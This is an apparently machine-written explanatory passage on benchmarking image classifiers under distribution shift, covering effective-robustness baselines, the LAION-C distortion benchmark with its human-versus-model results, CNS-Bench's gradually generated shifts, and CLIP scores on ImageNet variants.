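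Suppose a network trained on ImageNet gets 70% on ImageNet's validation images and 40% on web pictures, while a web-trained network gets 50% and 60%. Both get 55% on a shifted test set. Relative to their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, the web-trained network gains 5 points and the other loses 15, so the web-trained network looks more robust. Relative to their accuracy on web pictures, the web-trained network loses 5 points and the other gains 15, so the ImageNet-trained network looks more robust.

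Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. Models trained on YFCC mostly did better on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but mostly did worse than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. The researchers built such test sets by holding out web images and labelling them automatically from their captions.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both scores at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out images from the web dataset, the baseline is

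logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

The fitted line becomes a plane with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b. The fit for LAION uses 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two. The table gives the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained on LAION alone.

| Test set | Baseline from ImageNet accuracy (points) | Baseline from ImageNet and LAION accuracy (points) |
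|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 |

The plane also fits much better than the line, accounting for 98% of the variation between models on ImageNet-R, compared with 22%. For larger LAION-trained models not used in the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

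Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once accuracy on both kinds of familiar image is held constant. This fits the finding about styles, because held-out LAION images presumably include drawings and product graphics, so a model's accuracy on them already reflects some skill with renditions. The new baseline changes the explanation of CLIP's lead, but the lead remains in practice, and CLIP would still sort cartoons better than a ResNet-50.

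The method needs a test set from each model's training distribution, so it cannot assess OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. It also assumes that ImageNet and the web data resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, which is doubtful if the web data already include images like those in the shifted set.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Noise, blur, fog and JPEG artefacts are as common on the web as drawings, so ImageNet-C has the same problem as ImageNet-R. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) responded in *LAION-C* with six deliberately artificial distortions.

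| Distortion | What the program does to the image |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent vertical strokes |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures |
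| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches from other photographs, each 16 pixels wide |

Each distortion has five intensity levels. The strongest stickers hide about 92% of the object, and the strongest shapes about 93%. The images come from the ImageNet validation set, grouped into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat, chair and tool, because people cannot reliably choose among 1,000 classes. There are 273 images per class, which gives 131,040 distorted images in total. Random guessing scores about 6%.

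Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C:

- **Search.** Looking for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts in LAION quickly turned up photographs with similar damage.
- **Difficulty.** On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the scores of strong models bunch together near the top. On LAION-C they are lower and more varied.
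- **Feature distance.** The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages and spread of a network's internal features on two sets of images, and a larger value means that the sets differ more. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The feature distance is the most direct of these. Difficulty is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose distortions that challenged current models and set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would score at chance. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist on the web, so the distortions are better described as rare there than absent.

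The LAION-C study tested 58 models. For nine models pre-trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs, it reports a standard deviation in accuracy of about 27 points on LAION-C, against about 10 on other shifted test sets. The 27 points reflect differences between intensity levels as well as between models, because the calculation covers every level, and accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to chance across them. Sets such as ImageNetV2 have no levels, so their figures don't include this variation.

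Individual scores show more clearly that LAION-C separates strong models. Two mid-sized vision transformers get 85.4% and 85.5% on the ImageNet validation set but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. The lower-scoring model was pre-trained on LAION, but it also cuts images into coarser patches. Across 40 models that reach at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C is 0.66, so the two benchmarks rank about one pair of models in six in opposite orders.

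The distortions do not destroy all the information in the images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a very large vision transformer on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. They did this only to test how much a model could still learn from the images, and they advise against training on LAION-C for any other purpose.

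### People against models

Nineteen students classified the same kinds of image in a darkened laboratory, for 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, a student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. EVA and EVA-02 are vision transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of images before they trained on labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose chat models, which Li and colleagues tested on a sample of 48,000 images.

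| | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 (large) | EVA (giant) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
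| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Average | 19.9 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

The best models match the best people on vertical lines and glitched images, fall slightly behind them on mosaics, and beat them by a wide margin on the other three distortions. Each participant saw two distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so the "best person" in a row is the best of about six people. A score on 300 pictures varies by about 3 points by chance, so the small gaps in the first three rows mean little.

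Two of the three large gaps, those on geometric shapes and stickers, need more caution because the paper gives conflicting scores for the large vision transformer before fine-tuning. On shapes, it reports an average of 64% in one place, but the scores for the separate levels average 12%. The lead on the luminance checkerboard does not have this problem.

EVA and EVA-02 were pre-trained on mixed collections of about 30 and 38 million images, yet they beat the very large transformer pre-trained on two billion LAION pairs, which averaged 57.3%. The amount of web data is evidently not all that matters. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to fill in hidden parts of images helps them recognize covered objects. The results of BEiT-v2, another family trained this way, fit that suggestion on stickers (44% for the large version) but not on shapes (12%).

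Models also make different mistakes from people. The researchers measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

Here p_observed is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_chance is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both get 60% right, p_chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they then agree on 68% of the images, κ = 0.33. The measured values ran from about 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that the person and the model made mistakes on exactly the same images. Some models still classified pictures whose object was almost entirely covered, probably from the strips of background that remained visible, so their higher accuracy than people on such images partly reflects skill at using context.

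GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. Later chat models may well score higher, so the table is a poor guide to how chat models compare with people in late 2026.

### Shifts that grow gradually

*CNS-Bench* (short for Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark) takes a different approach and generates its test images. The images show 14 changes of weather and style, such as snow, each at five strengths. For every ImageNet class, the researchers produced them as follows:

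1. They adjusted the text input of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, until its pictures of the class resembled ImageNet's. A ResNet-50 then classified 74% of the unshifted pictures correctly, up from 68%.
2. They trained a small add-on to the generator, called a LoRA adapter, to capture the difference between, for example, "dog" and "dog in snow".
3. They generated each picture repeatedly with the adapter at different strengths. If θ stands for the generator's parameters and s for the strength, the modified generator uses θ + s × θ_adapter. Switching the adapter off during the early steps of generation keeps the layout of the picture roughly the same.
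4. They discarded pictures that no longer showed the class. Four automatic checks compared each picture with the class name and with its unshifted version, and two alarms were enough to reject it. On hand-labelled pictures, this removed 88% of the bad ones and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter that used only CLIP's match between picture and text wrongly removed 36%, mostly hard pictures, which made the classifiers look better than they were.

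Increasing the strength of a shift gradually shows each classifier's failure point, the lowest strength at which it misclassifies a given picture. One network may fail at the first snowflakes and another only when snow covers most of the object. A test with snow at a single strength could rank them either way, depending on the strength chosen.

The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with both the kind and the strength of the shift. Networks pre-trained without labels were more robust to the shifts than networks pre-trained on a larger labeled dataset. Visual state-space models, which process image patches as a sequence without comparing every pair, did better than transformers and convolutional networks.

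The benchmark allows controlled tests, but a web-trained classifier has probably been trained on similar images. Stable Diffusion also learned from web images, so it draws snow and cartoons much as they appear online.

### What the older sets still separate

Li and colleagues describe recent models' scores on the ImageNet-era test sets as saturating, but smaller web-trained models still score differently on them. The CLIP models below are vision transformers of similar size, with image patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. Scores for the first two come from the 2023 study of look-alikes, and scores for the third come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

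| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 63.4 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 21.6 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 49.4 | 46.1 |
| ObjectNet | 44.1 | 43.9 | – |

The first two models differ mainly in their training data and are almost equally accurate on the validation set, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. But the one trained on LAION is 7 points better on sketches and 10 points worse on ImageNet-A. The two models with OpenAI's data differ by 3 points on the validation set and by more than 16 on ImageNet-A. For models like these, scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch still add information to the validation score, although the last two partly reflect how many drawings the training data contained.

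Corrupted images remain hard for this generation of CLIP. Huang and colleagues measured 25.5% accuracy for the ViT-B/16 model on ImageNet-C, 41 points below its score on clean images. This figure probably refers to the highest severity level, as is usual in work on adapting models during testing, so it is not comparable with averages over all five levels. They also tested more than 20 methods that adapt CLIP to unlabelled test images. The best raised average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch from 57.2% to 63.0%. On corrupted images, the best method reached only 30.9%, and two others fell below 5%. Blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, but training on web data did not by itself teach this model to classify them well.
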